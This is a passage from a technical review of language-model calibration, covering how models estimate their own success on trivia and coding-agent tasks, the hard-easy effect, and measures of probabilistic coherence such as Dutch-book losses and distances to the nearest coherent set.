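Averages can also make people's predictions look more accurate than they were. In the trivia game, people's average prediction was within 0.4 questions of their average score, but their individual predictions missed by 3.5 questions on average, compared with 3.4 for ChatGPT-4o. People's errors went both ways and largely canceled out in the average, while ChatGPT-4o's were mostly in the same direction.

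The participants also rated their confidence in each answer, but the main analyses used these ratings to measure discrimination and did not compare the average rating with the estimated totals. In the drawing game, Gemini's ratings distinguished right guesses from wrong ones fairly well (AUROC 0.74), even though its estimate of the total correct was off by more than 13. The AUROC is imprecise because only about 28 of Gemini's 600 guesses were right.

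For people in the trivia game, we can compare the two kinds of judgment without knowing the average rating. The lowest rating on the scale was 50%, so ratings for 22 answers must add up to at least 11. Afterwards, people estimated that they had answered only 9.7 correctly on average, so they also showed the confidence-frequency effect, with a gap of at least 1.3 answers. We can't use this method to tell whether the chatbots showed the effect, because all their average estimates were above 11.

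### Predicting success on coding tasks

Models increasingly work as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps by running commands and editing files. A user who can run only some tasks wants to know beforehand which will succeed and how many. Two studies asked models for the probability of success on each task. The averages they report are means of these probabilities, so they show the total that the model's confidences imply, which may differ from the total the model would give if asked directly.

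In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) first asked Llama, GPT and Claude models how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 short Python tasks, and separately had them try each one. Every model's average estimate was higher than its actual success rate. Overconfidence fell steadily as Claude models became more capable, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

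Their second experiment tested whether models learn from their own successes and failures. A model was offered nine tasks in a row. It could decline a task or accept it, earning $1 for a correct solution and losing $1 for a wrong one. The researchers built 512 such sequences, mixing tasks that every tested model had solved with tasks that every one had failed, so that the chance of success was 50%. The earlier offers and results stayed in the conversation, and the researchers instructed the model to treat a failure on an accepted task as a sign of overconfidence.

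By the ninth offer, every model's average predicted chance of success was still above 50%. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its stated confidence only a little, but it went from accepting most offers to accepting about half, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1's confidence and decisions changed little, and its expected profit stayed near zero. Barkan and colleagues attribute Sonnet's much larger change in decisions than in confidence to risk aversion, since a cautious decision-maker whose confidence is near the threshold for accepting will decline many more offers after a small drop.

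The third experiment used 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a test in which an agent must fix a reported problem in a real software project. Each model could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command, and estimated its probability of success after each one. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, although the researchers had expected predictions to improve as the models learned more about the task. Only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten models, became substantially less overconfident. Models that reason at length before answering did no better than the others.

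Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, ran a similar test on 100 harder tasks from SWE-bench Pro. One copy of a model attempted each task, and a second copy estimated the chance of success before, during and after the attempt. The second copy saw only the task and the existing code before the attempt, the work so far during it, and the finished solution afterwards. In a final variant, the researchers told the second copy to look for bugs before giving an estimate. Because there were 100 tasks, the average estimate in percent equals the number of successes it implies.

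| Model | Tasks solved | Before | A quarter of the way | Three quarters of the way | After | After looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35 | 70 | 67 | 47 | 73 | 61 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22 | 99 | 87 | 67 | 77 | 62 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27 | 64 | 58 | 17 | 61 | 47 |

Nearly all of these figures are far too high. The exception is Claude three quarters of the way through, when its estimates implied 17 successes and it achieved 27. All three models became less confident as they worked, but their confidence fell by about the same amount on tasks that succeeded and tasks that failed. A user who stopped the agent whenever its confidence dropped would therefore have abandoned good attempts along with bad ones.

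Showing the models the finished solution did not make their estimates better at separating successes from failures. For all three models, the AUROC was slightly higher before the attempt than after it (0.64 against 0.55 for Claude, for example), although with 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution makes the reviewing model more confident. In one case, a model estimated a 45% chance of success before the attempt because it lacked the exact name of a browser setting. It raised the estimate to 82% after reviewing a neat solution, which failed.

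The two studies found opposite changes in confidence during a task. Confidence rose in the Claude Sonnet models that Barkan and colleagues tested and fell in the Claude Opus 4.5 model that Kaddour and colleagues tested. The Sonnet models judged their own work after every step, while in the later study a second copy of the model read a record of the work, with instructions to consider signs of confusion. The tasks and model versions also differed. Neither study varied these conditions one at a time, so it is unclear which of them explains the difference.

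### Overconfidence on hard tests and underconfidence on easy ones

The size of these gaps depends partly on how hard the tasks are. People tend to be overconfident on hard tests and less overconfident, or even underconfident, on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in 11 models from 2024 and 2025, with a preregistered analysis. Across six sets of questions, the models' average confidence was 88% and their average accuracy was 79%.

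That overall gap of nine points combines large errors in opposite directions. On 86 logic problems from the LSAT, an American law school admission test, GPT-4o's confidences implied 74 right answers, but it got 31. On 995 science questions, the confidences of OpenAI's o3 implied 822 right answers, but it got 976. A test's difficulty also depends on the model. On the same LSAT problems, o3 was right 97% of the time with an average confidence of 82%.

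When tests are compared by accuracy, anything that happens to lower accuracy on one test makes that test look harder and the model look more overconfident. Michael and colleagues avoided this problem with a new set of questions, LifeEval, whose difficulty they controlled. They told the model a person's sex and an age the person had reached, then asked it to guess the age at death and to give the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables supplied the true probability for each guess.

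For guesses that had to be within one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. For guesses within 20 years, confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. The true probability rose by 82 points from the hardest version to the easiest, but confidence rose by only 46. If confidence responds too weakly to difficulty, models will be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones.

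The researchers measured the strength of the hard-easy effect as the slope of overconfidence against difficulty. A slope of 0 means no effect, and a slope near 1 means that confidence hardly changes with difficulty. The average was 0.17 for the five reasoning models and 0.73 for the six others, including Claude Haiku 3 at almost exactly 1. Some reasoning models may have done well because they had memorized the life tables. Their written reasoning showed strong signs of this in over 70% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Claude Sonnet 3.7 had a slope of 0.18 and showed such signs in only one of its 751 answers, so memorization does not explain the whole advantage.

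Gigerenzer and colleagues argued that the hard-easy effect in people comes from the selection of misleading questions, and predicted that it would vanish if researchers sampled hard and easy questions in the same way. They cited a 1987 experiment by Ronis and Yates in which people were more overconfident on trivia than on predictions of basketball games, although they got fewer of the games right. The games could not have been selected for being misleading because they had not yet been played. LifeEval's questions were not chosen to mislead either, yet the effect in language models was large. Selection therefore cannot fully explain the effect in language models, whatever its role in people.

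The hard-easy effect also changes how we should read the studies of coding agents. The models in Kaddour and colleagues' study solved only 22 to 35 of the 100 tasks, and we would expect the most overconfidence on tasks this hard. Subtracting 40 or 50 points from the same agents' estimates on routine work could make those estimates less accurate.

### Is a model's total the sum of its ratings?

A model asked how many of its answers are correct could add up its confidence in each one or judge its performance as a whole. The sum would contain no information beyond the individual confidence ratings and would include every error in those ratings. A separate judgment could be more accurate than the sum, as it was for the Konstanz students on general knowledge, or less accurate, as it was on questions about cities.

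People do not estimate their total correct simply by adding up their confidence ratings. In the trivia game, their average estimate was lower than any possible sum of those ratings. But they do seem to use their ratings when they can remember them. In the second Konstanz experiment, different groups estimated their totals after every 50, 10, 5 or 2 answers. From series of 50 to series of 2, the gap between average confidence and the estimated total shrank from 18.9 to 6.9 percentage points on general knowledge and from 15.7 to 3.3 on cities. If people had merely been using the two response scales differently, the length of the series should not have mattered.

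A language model's ratings usually remain in the conversation, so it could add 50 of them as easily as two, without having to remember them. ChatGPT-4's estimate in the drawing game rose from 13.2 beforehand to 16.1 afterwards. The later estimate may have been a sum of overconfident ratings, or a list of plausible guesses may have raised the model's overall judgment, much as finished code seems to reassure a reviewer. The published averages fit both explanations. The studies of newer models described above can't show which is right, because the models were asked about only one answer or task at a time. Michael and colleagues leave estimates of whole test scores to future research.

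A first experiment could give a model the same 50 questions in two separate conversations. In one, the model would state the probability that each of its answers is correct. In the other, it would answer without stating probabilities and then estimate how many answers it got right. A large difference between the sum of the probabilities and the estimate would rule out that the model made the estimate by simply adding up its confidence in each answer. Agreement would be harder to interpret, since both figures could come from the same general impression of how hard the questions were.

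To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to change the ratings without changing the answers. They could edit the conversation so that every stated confidence is ten percentage points lower, then ask for the total. A model that adds up its ratings would lower its estimate by five out of 50. They could also tell the model, truthfully or not, what similar models had scored on similar tests. A model that adds up its ratings would not change its estimate in response, but one that uses earlier tests as a reference class would move its estimate towards those scores.

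With many such trials, the researchers could fit

$$T=a+bS+cR$$

where *T* is the model's estimate of its total, *S* is the sum of the ratings shown in the conversation, and *R* is the earlier score the model was told about. Because the researchers would set the changes to *S* and *R* at random, *b* and *c* would measure how much each one influences the estimate. Pure addition means that *b* is 1 and *c* is 0. A judgment that relies only on earlier tests would have *b* at 0 and *c* above 0. The results from Konstanz suggest that people would fall somewhere in between, with *b* larger for short series.

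Michael and colleagues recommend asking for both an estimated score and how certain that estimate is. They give the example of a student who is convinced she failed an exam that she passed. She underestimated her score and was too certain of her estimate, and neither a list of item confidences nor a single estimated total would reveal both errors. A model could similarly be asked for a probability for each possible total.

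## How to measure whether a set of probabilities is coherent

We can find contradictions in a model's probabilities without an answer key by comparing its estimate of how many of its claims are correct with the sum of its confidences in those claims. Probability theory provides many other checks of this kind.

### Identities that need no answer key

The table lists five rules that every coherent set of probabilities satisfies and gives numbers that violate each one. $P(B\mid A)$ is the probability of *B* if *A* is true.

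| Relation | Rule | Numbers that break it |
|---|---|---|
| A claim and its negation | $P(A)+P(\text{not }A)=1$ | 0.5 and 0.7 |
| Answers of which exactly one is right | The probabilities add up to 1 | 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3 |
| *A* implies *B* | $P(A)\le P(B)$ | 0.6 for Paris, 0.5 for France |
| Product rule | $P(A\text{ and }B)=P(A)\,P(B\mid A)$ | 0.3 for both, but 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 |
| Law of total probability | $P(A)=P(A\mid B)P(B)+P(A\mid\text{not }B)P(\text{not }B)$ | 0.7 for *A*, but 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5 |

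Some relations between claims only limit a probability to a range. For example, the two claims in the first section each have a probability of 0.9, so the probability that both are true could be anywhere from 0.8 to 0.9.

The confidences in a list of competing answers should add up to 1 only if the list is complete. If a model names three possible birthplaces with confidences that add up to 0.8, the other 0.2 may belong to places it did not name. A sum above 1 is incoherent even if the list is incomplete, because at most one of the places can be right.

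In the example used throughout the rest of this section, a question has three possible answers, A, B and C, exactly one of which is right, and a model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. Any two of these probabilities are coherent together, because no pair adds up to more than 1, but all three are incoherent because they add up to 1.3 instead of 1.

### The size of the violation

The simplest measure of incoherence is the gap between the two sides of a rule. The probabilities of the three answers sum to 1.3 instead of 1, so the gap is 0.3. Matta and colleagues use the same kind of gap for the product rule. When A implies B, they use $\max(0,\,P(A)-P(B))$, which is zero if $P(A)$ is no greater than $P(B)$, as the rule requires.

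The same gap between two probabilities for a claim can be more serious near 0 or 1 than near 0.5. Suppose a model assigns 0.5 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation. The second figure implies a probability of 0.4 for the claim, which is 0.1 lower than the first. If the model instead assigns 0.89 to the claim and 0.01 to its negation, the second figure implies 0.99 for the claim. The gap is again 0.1, but the chance that the claim is false is 11% by the first figure and only 1% by the second.

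Log-odds capture this difference. The log-odds of a probability *p* are

$$\operatorname{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

On the log-odds scale, 0.5 and 0.4 are 0.41 apart, while 0.89 and 0.99 are 2.50 apart. For the three answers, we can measure the inconsistency as the amount we must subtract from each log-odds value to make the probabilities add up to 1. That amount is about 0.45, which turns 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3 into 0.49, 0.30 and 0.21. The drawback is that the log-odds of 0 and 1 are infinite, so a model that rounds 0.995 up to 1 can turn a small inconsistency into an infinite one.

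Gaps are also hard to compare between rules. It isn't obvious whether missing the product rule by 0.1 is as bad as missing the negation rule by 0.1.

### A guaranteed betting loss

Violations of different probability rules can be compared by how much money they would make a bettor certain to lose. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a claim is true and nothing if it is false. A fair price is 60 cents for someone who gives the claim a probability of 0.6. At the model's prices, contracts on A, B and C cost $1.30 together and pay back $1 whichever answer is right, so a bettor who buys all three loses 30 cents. If the prices had added up to 80 cents, a bettor who sold all three would have lost 20 cents.

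A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, the word "incoherent" comes from Bruno de Finetti, who used it for degrees of belief that are open to a Dutch book. This definition is equivalent to the one used so far, because a Dutch book exists exactly when no probability distribution could produce all the numbers. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) uses this equivalence to test language models.

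For a larger set of claims, a computer can find the worst Dutch book by linear programming, a standard method for maximizing a quantity under linear constraints. Let $q_i$ be the confidence in claim *i* and $a_i$ the number of contracts the bettor buys, with negative numbers for sales. Let $y_i(\omega)$ be 1 if the claim is true in situation $\omega$ and 0 if it is false. The program chooses the $a_i$ to make *L* as large as possible, subject to

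$$\sum_i a_i\,\big(q_i-y_i(\omega)\big)\ge L\ \text{ for every possible }\omega,\qquad -1\le a_i\le 1$$

The largest *L* is the guaranteed loss. It is zero if the set is coherent and 0.30 for the three answers.

Without the limit on $a_i$, the loss could be arbitrarily large. For example, a bettor who bought a hundred of each contract would lose 30 dollars. The measure therefore depends on how we limit or rescale the bets. If the bettor may hold only one contract in total, split equally among the three answers, the loss is 0.10 dollars, or 23% of the money paid. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002), in *Measures of incoherence*, divide the sure loss by a normalization and compare several choices, based on the viewpoints of the gambler, the bookmaker and a neutral observer.

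### The distance to the nearest coherent set

Another approach measures how much the probabilities would have to change to become coherent. *Measuring Inconsistency in Probabilistic Knowledge Bases* (2012) uses the smallest upward and downward changes that restore consistency. In the example, the changes must add up to at least 0.3, and at least one of them must be 0.1 or more.

These figures equal the two betting losses, 0.30 with one contract per answer and 0.10 with one contract in total. De Bona and Finger (2014), in *Notes on measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic*, showed that this match is general. Computer scientists had proposed the distances because linear programs could calculate them, and philosophers had independently proposed the Dutch-book losses that they equal.

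Adding up the changes does not always identify a single nearest set. We could lower each answer by 0.1, or lower A alone from 0.6 to 0.3, and the changes would add up to 0.3 both ways. Squared changes settle the matter:

$$d(q)=\min_{p\ \text{coherent}}\ \sum_i (p_i-q_i)^2$$

The minimum is at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, where *d* is 3 × 0.1² = 0.03.

In *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, Hess and Levine (2024) generalize this formula by replacing the squared difference with other functions of $p_i$ and $q_i$. They prove that the nearest coherent set is unique if some coherent set is a finite distance away and the function is strictly convex in $p_i$, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere. The squared difference is strictly convex, but the absolute difference is not.

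One of their main examples is the binary Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the extra surprise to expect from using $q_i$ when the true probability is $p_i$:

$$p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}+(1-p_i)\ln\frac{1-p_i}{1-q_i}$$

With this distance, shifting all the log-odds equally gives the nearest coherent set for exclusive answers, which is the 0.49, 0.30 and 0.21 found above. The choice of distance matters more when a model gives different confidences to two wordings of the same claim. If they are 0.99 and 0.5, this distance gives a compromise of 0.91, while swapping $p_i$ and $q_i$ in the formula gives the plain average, about 0.75. Hess and Levine show that the swapped version is statistically better if each confidence is a frequency from independent trials, because it then gives the maximum-likelihood estimate.

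Hess and Levine also suggest using these distances to look for beliefs inside a language model. An earlier method trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, so that its probabilities for a statement and its negation would add up to 1. They would extend the training to larger groups of related statements. If the probabilities stayed far from coherent, either the model had no settled belief about the statements or the probe had failed to find it.

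### Incoherent probabilities always have a better alternative

The nearest coherent set in the example is also more accurate than the original, whichever answer is right. The table shows each set's total squared error, which is the Brier score multiplied by the number of claims.

| Right answer | Error of 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 | Error of 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.03 |
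| B | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.03 |
| C | 1.01 | 0.98 | 0.03 |

Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved that this always happens. Their theorem covers any continuous proper scoring rule, with the penalties for the separate claims added together. It has two parts:

- For every incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set has a strictly lower total penalty in every possible situation.
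- For a coherent set, no other set has a penalty that is as low or lower in every possible situation.

De Finetti had already studied the case of squared error. In the proof, each possible situation is a point whose coordinates are 1 for true claims and 0 for false ones, which gives (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) in the example. A set of probabilities is coherent exactly when it is a weighted average of such points, so here the coherent sets form a triangle. The model's numbers lie outside it, and moving them to the nearest point of the triangle brings them closer to all three corners. The squared distance to a corner is the squared error if that answer is right, so the move lowers the error whichever answer is right. For other scoring rules, the proof replaces squared distance with a matching measure called a Bregman divergence.

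Hess and Levine note that moving from an incoherent set of probabilities to the nearest coherent one lowers the penalty by at least the distance between the two, provided the distance measure matches the scoring rule. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) extends the theorem to some scoring rules that do not simply add up the penalties for separate claims.

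Even with the theorem, a coherent set can have a larger error than an incoherent one. Lowering only A's probability gives the coherent set 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, but if A is right, the error rises from 0.41 to 0.74. The guaranteed reduction in error can also be small compared with the error that remains. In the example the reduction is 0.03, while the error depends mostly on which answer is right.

The reduction also applies only to the total. If A is right, lowering its confidence from 0.6 to 0.5 makes that number less accurate, but the total improves because B and C improve by more.

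### Testing forecasts before the outcomes are known

Coherence measures are especially useful for forecasts, because nobody can score a forecast until the outcome is known. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) investigates whether a model's consistency predicts how accurate its forecasts will be.

The researchers started with 242 questions from the forecasting sites Manifold and Metaculus and 1,000 questions that a model had written from news articles. All concerned events after the tested models' training data ended, and the outcomes were known by the time of the study. GPT-4o combined the questions into logically related sets, such as "Will P happen?", "Will Q happen?" and "Will both happen?". The researchers used ten checks, including versions of four of the five rules in the first table. They tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic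 and Meta, asking each question separately. They tested most of the models both with and without written reasoning.

Their main measure is a Dutch book with a more realistic bookmaker. A bookmaker who never changed prices could lose any amount, so theirs raises the price of a claim as people buy it. A trader who moves the price from $q_i$ to $p_i$ earns $\ln(p_i/q_i)$ if the claim is true and $\ln\frac{1-p_i}{1-q_i}$ if it is false. Either amount can be negative. The arbitrage measure is the largest total profit that a trader can guarantee:

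$$V(q)=\max_{p}\ \min_{\omega}\ \sum_i\left[y_i(\omega)\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}+\big(1-y_i(\omega)\big)\ln\frac{1-p_i}{1-q_i}\right]$$

For the three answers, the trader does best by moving the prices to 0.49, 0.30 and 0.21, which earns about 0.067 whichever answer is right. This profit equals the Kullback–Leibler distance to the nearest coherent set, so the betting and distance measures are equal here.

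For a claim at *q* and its negation at *r*, the formula simplifies to

$$V=-2\ln\left(\sqrt{q(1-r)}+\sqrt{(1-q)\,r}\right)$$

This gives 0.010 for the pair 0.5 and 0.6, and 0.057 for the pair 0.89 and 0.01. Paleka and colleagues counted a violation when *V* was at least 0.01, so small differences between runs did not count.

A frequentist measure treats small inconsistencies as sampling noise. It compares the violation with the error we would expect from a forecaster who simulated the world 400 times and reported how often each event occurred.

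The table gives the correlation between models' average violations and their Brier scores. A positive number means less consistent models made worse forecasts. The last two columns show how often OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, exceeded the threshold. All the figures use the arbitrage measure.

| Check | Correlation, forecasting sites | Correlation, news | o1-mini violations, forecasting sites | o1-mini violations, news |
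|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product rule, two claims | 0.92 | 0.71 | 41% | 66% |
| Product rule, three claims | 0.78 | 0.75 | 30% | 54% |
| Limits on "P and Q" | 0.68 | 0.54 | 24% | 23% |
| Claim and negation | 0.60 | −0.36 | 58% | 52% |
| Implication | 0.51 | 0.21 | 27% | 18% |
| Total probability | 0.20 | −0.11 | 47% | 45% |
| All ten checks | 0.62 | 0.49 | – | – |

The product rule predicted accuracy best on both sets of questions, so its high correlation is less likely to be luck. Most of the other correlations are weak evidence, because the researchers compared at most 14 combinations of model and prompt, and a correlation of 0.5 can easily arise by chance with so few. They also acknowledge that stronger models may simply be better at both tasks. Models' error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the same Brier scores, not far below the 0.62 and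 0.49 for all ten checks. The frequentist measure had higher correlations, at 0.85 and 0.66.

Paleka and colleagues then tried to improve forecasts by making them consistent. For each question, their program generated a related one, such as its negation, and obtained GPT-4o mini's forecasts for both. It then calculated the consistent prices that the trader would choose and returned the new price for the original question as the corrected forecast. In most versions, they repeated the procedure on the corrected forecasts. The results below are for the news questions after four rounds.

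| Rule used for the correction | Average violation of that rule | Average over ten checks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.036 → 0.004 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013 → 0.002 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Total probability | 0.015 → 0.007 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Each correction reduced violations of its own rule, but the researchers concluded that the method did not reliably improve accuracy or consistency on other checks. The evidence is clearest for negation, where the correction more than doubled violations of the two-claim product rule and made the forecasts less accurate. Correcting with paraphrases or total probability slightly improved the Brier score, and the total-probability correction cut the average across the ten checks by almost half.

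These results are consistent with the theorem of Predd and colleagues, which guarantees a lower total penalty for a whole set of claims, because the program kept only one number from each set. The program also built a new set for every question, so the corrected forecasts could still disagree. For example, if three wordings of a question get 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, averaging each of the first two with the next one gives about 0.55 and 0.65.

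Using all ten checks would have taken 49 model calls per question, and four nested rounds would have cost about 2,500 dollars per question even with a cheap model. Passing only a few checks does not prove that a model is skilled, because a model that gives 50% to everything satisfies the rules for negation, paraphrase and total probability.

### Limited reasoners and degrees of incoherence

No person or computer can be fully coherent. Thirty unrelated yes/no claims have over a billion combinations of true and false, and a general test of coherence has to allow for all of them. De Bona and Finger note that checking coherence is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, although good algorithms can handle many large cases.

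Coherence also requires certainty about every logical truth. Someone who has not calculated the thousandth digit of π might sensibly give each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1, although only one is mathematically possible. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, trace this problem to the statistician Leonard Savage's challenge to represent uncertainty in a way that lets people learn from thinking or computing alone. If everyone fails the standard, measuring anyone against it may seem pointless.

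The philosopher Julia Staffel replies that it is still better to be less incoherent. According to Konek's summary in *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, she argues that incoherent probabilities can always be nudged towards coherence in a way that guarantees they become more accurate and less open to Dutch books. Konek thinks the argument needs only a small change.

In the example, going halfway to the nearest coherent set gives 0.55, 0.35 and 0.25. The guaranteed betting loss falls from 0.30 to 0.15. The squared error falls by 0.0225 whichever answer is right, which is three quarters of the reduction from the full correction. As lowering A alone showed, only some ways of reducing incoherence are sure to reduce the squared error, so a model with a lower incoherence score is not necessarily more accurate.

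The reply also requires a measure of how incoherent a set of probabilities is, and different measures can rank the same sets differently. Staffel (2015) compared several in *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions* and favoured one Dutch-book measure and a corresponding distance measure.

The objection is strongest for long chains of reasoning. It does not apply when a model assigns 0.5 to a claim and 0.7 to its negation, because checking whether the two probabilities sum to 1 takes one addition.

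### Whether the numbers represent beliefs

All these measures start from a set of probabilities, so the result depends on how researchers obtain them. Filbry and colleagues ask related questions in separate chats and also in one chat. Asking in separate chats tests whether a single distribution could account for all the model's replies. Asking in one chat is an easier test, because a model that has just assigned a claim a probability of 0.6 can subtract that from 1 when it is asked about the negation.

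When confidence is estimated from repeated answers, the check on exclusive answers can never fail. If A, B and C appear in 60%, 30% and 10% of a model's runs, for example, these shares automatically add up to 1. Only checks between different questions are informative. Even then, the shares represent the model's beliefs only if its answers vary as much as it is uncertain. Matta and colleagues call this assumption sampling faithfulness. It can easily be false, since a person who is 60% sure of an answer may give that answer every time.

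Changing the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, can make its answer frequencies incoherent even though the model itself is unchanged. Suppose a model answers yes or no with a single token. At temperature 1, it outputs yes 60% of the time to "Is P true?", 60% of the time to "If P is true, is Q true?" and 36% of the time to "Are both true?". These frequencies obey the product rule, because 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. At temperature 0.5, which makes likely tokens even more likely, the same model outputs yes 69%, 69% and 24% of the time. Under the product rule, the last figure should be 48%, twice the observed 24%.

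A violation in sampled answers can therefore come from incoherent beliefs or from sampling that does not reflect the model's beliefs. To help tell these apart, Matta and colleagues test whether confidence stays the same when they reword a question. If it does and the violations remain, they attribute the incoherence to the model's beliefs. The temperature example shows a limit of this test, because a model could give the same frequencies for every wording and still break the product rule only because of the temperature setting.

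## What tests on logically related questions have found

In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) asked GPT-4 and three other models about pairs of future events. The models' estimates violated the rules of probability in much the same systematic ways as people's do. Six studies from 2026 found large violations in some newer models and very small ones in others, but one study's headline figure also counts coherent confidences as violations.

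### Near certainty in several answers at once

Matta and colleagues call their set of tests C1 in the paper and CoherenceBench in the conference abstract. They ran most of the tests on Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, an open model that reasons at length before answering. They asked it each question 16 times and measured its confidence by the number it stated after answering, by P(True), and by agreement among the runs.

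One study added up the model's confidence in all the different answers it gave to each of 1,500 short factual questions from the SimpleQA test. The total for a question should be at most 1. On average, it differed from 1 by 5.06 for stated confidence and by 4.13 for P(True). A total can't fall below 0, so most of this error must come from totals that were far too high. For example, a model that gives six different answers over 16 runs and is nearly certain of each has a total of about 6.

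This is the clearest incoherence that C1 found. The model stated each confidence right after giving the answer, and models tend to be overconfident in their own answers, which may be part of the cause. The test also uses a language model to sort answers by meaning, and splitting one answer into two groups would count it twice. But Matta and colleagues cite audits in which such sorting was about 94% accurate. At that rate, about one answer in 16 would be in the wrong group, too few to raise a total of 1 to 6.

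Agreement, as noted earlier, always passes this test.

### Why confidences near 1 look consistent

Stated confidence did much better on the other rules. It missed C1's version of the product rule by only 0.060 on average. Matta and colleagues attribute such good results to saturation, where nearly all the confidences have an extreme value. If a model gives every claim a confidence of 1, the product rule holds because 1 = 1 × 1. An implication holds because 1 is not greater than 1, and rewording a question leaves the confidence at 1.

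The same confidence scores were only slightly better than chance at finding errors. Their AUROC was 0.559 for stated confidence and 0.596 for P(True), compared with 0.825 for agreement. Their calibration errors (RMSCE) were 0.778 and 0.700, compared with 0.251 for agreement.

Confidence values near 0 or 1 hide incoherence only when they are all at the same end. P(True) was also close to 0 or 1 for most answers, but it missed the product rule by 0.268. If P(True) is 1 for a whole question and 0 for one of its steps, the product of the steps is 0 and the rule is missed by 1.

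A test set should include rules that a model cannot satisfy by giving every claim the same confidence. A model that always gives 1 fails when asked about a claim and its negation, or about several competing answers. A model that always gives 0.5 passes the negation rule but fails the product rule, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5.

### A coherent model can fail the two-step tests

C1's most quoted figure comes from agreement, which varied widely. Matta and colleagues used questions from MuSiQue, a set in which each question requires two facts. For example, answering "In which city was the author of this novel born?" requires finding the author and then that person's birthplace.

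The tests use three confidences. Let *c* be the model's confidence in its answer to the whole question, and *f* its confidence in the correct answer to the first step. The researchers then tell the model the correct first answer and ask only the second step, where its confidence is *s*. They require that

$$c=f\,s\qquad\text{and}\qquad c\le s$$

When measured by agreement, the model's confidence deviated from the first rule by 0.257 on average and broke the second on 31.0% of questions. Matta and colleagues argue that the second step is strictly easier once the model knows the first answer, so its confidence should never fall.

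But a coherent model can break both rules. Suppose a model assigns a 90% probability to Ellis having written the novel, and 100% to Ellis having been born in Leeds. It assigns the other 10% to Moreau, the real author, and divides its probability for Moreau's birthplace among four French cities.

| Author | Birthplace | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ellis | Leeds | 0.9 |
| Moreau | Lyon | 0.025 |
| Moreau | Lille | 0.025 |
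| Moreau | Nice | 0.025 |
| Moreau | Nantes | 0.025 |

These probabilities add up to 1, so they are coherent. The model answers "Leeds" with a confidence of 0.9. When we tell it that Moreau wrote the novel, it splits its confidence among four cities, and its confidence in Leeds drops to 0.25. That breaks the second rule by 0.65. The first rule requires 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025 instead of 0.9, so the model breaks that rule by 0.875.

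The model was wrong about the author but made no mistake in logic. It should become less confident when it learns that its answer relied on a false belief. The two rules assume that an answer can be right only if it follows from the correct first step, and the model doesn't know in advance which first step is correct.

The law of total probability gives limits that every coherent model does satisfy:

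$$f\,s\;\le\;c\;\le\;f\,s+(1-f)$$

The lower limit is the probability of reaching one particular answer through the correct first step. The upper limit adds the probability the model assigns to all other first steps. In the example, *c* can range from 0.025 to 0.925, so 0.9 is allowed. If the model is certain of the correct first answer, *f* is 1 and *c* must equal *s*. Matta and colleagues measured all three numbers, so they could apply these limits to their existing data.

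Chance may also account for some of the 31%, because agreement over 16 runs is an imprecise measure of confidence. If a model's underlying confidence were 0.9 both before and after the hint, and any drop counted, two sets of 16 runs would show a drop on about 38% of questions. Matta and colleagues argue that sampling noise does not explain the violations, because the violations grew when the number of runs rose from 4 to 16. But they measured that increase in sensitivity to rewording, and they report no such comparison for the two-step rules.

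The researchers' own test, described in the previous section, also counts against blaming the model's beliefs. Under that test, violations point to the beliefs only if rewording a question leaves confidence unchanged, but rewording changed agreement by 0.163 on average.

The 31% therefore measures how often the model's answers became less uniform after it learned a correct fact, not how often the model was incoherent. This matters to anyone building a system that splits questions into steps, because confidence in the whole answer and confidence in the last step are not interchangeable.

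### Human feedback and step-by-step reasoning

Matta and colleagues repeated the tests on smaller samples to see what changes the results. In one comparison, they looked at reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people prefer. In another, they added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt.

| Change | Calibration error (RMSCE) | AUROC | Average miss of C1's product rule |
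|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF, Llama with 70 billion parameters | 0.365 → 0.325 | 0.591 → 0.498 | 15% larger |
| Step by step, Llama 3 with 8 billion | 0.271 → 0.212 | – | 0.244 → 0.144 |

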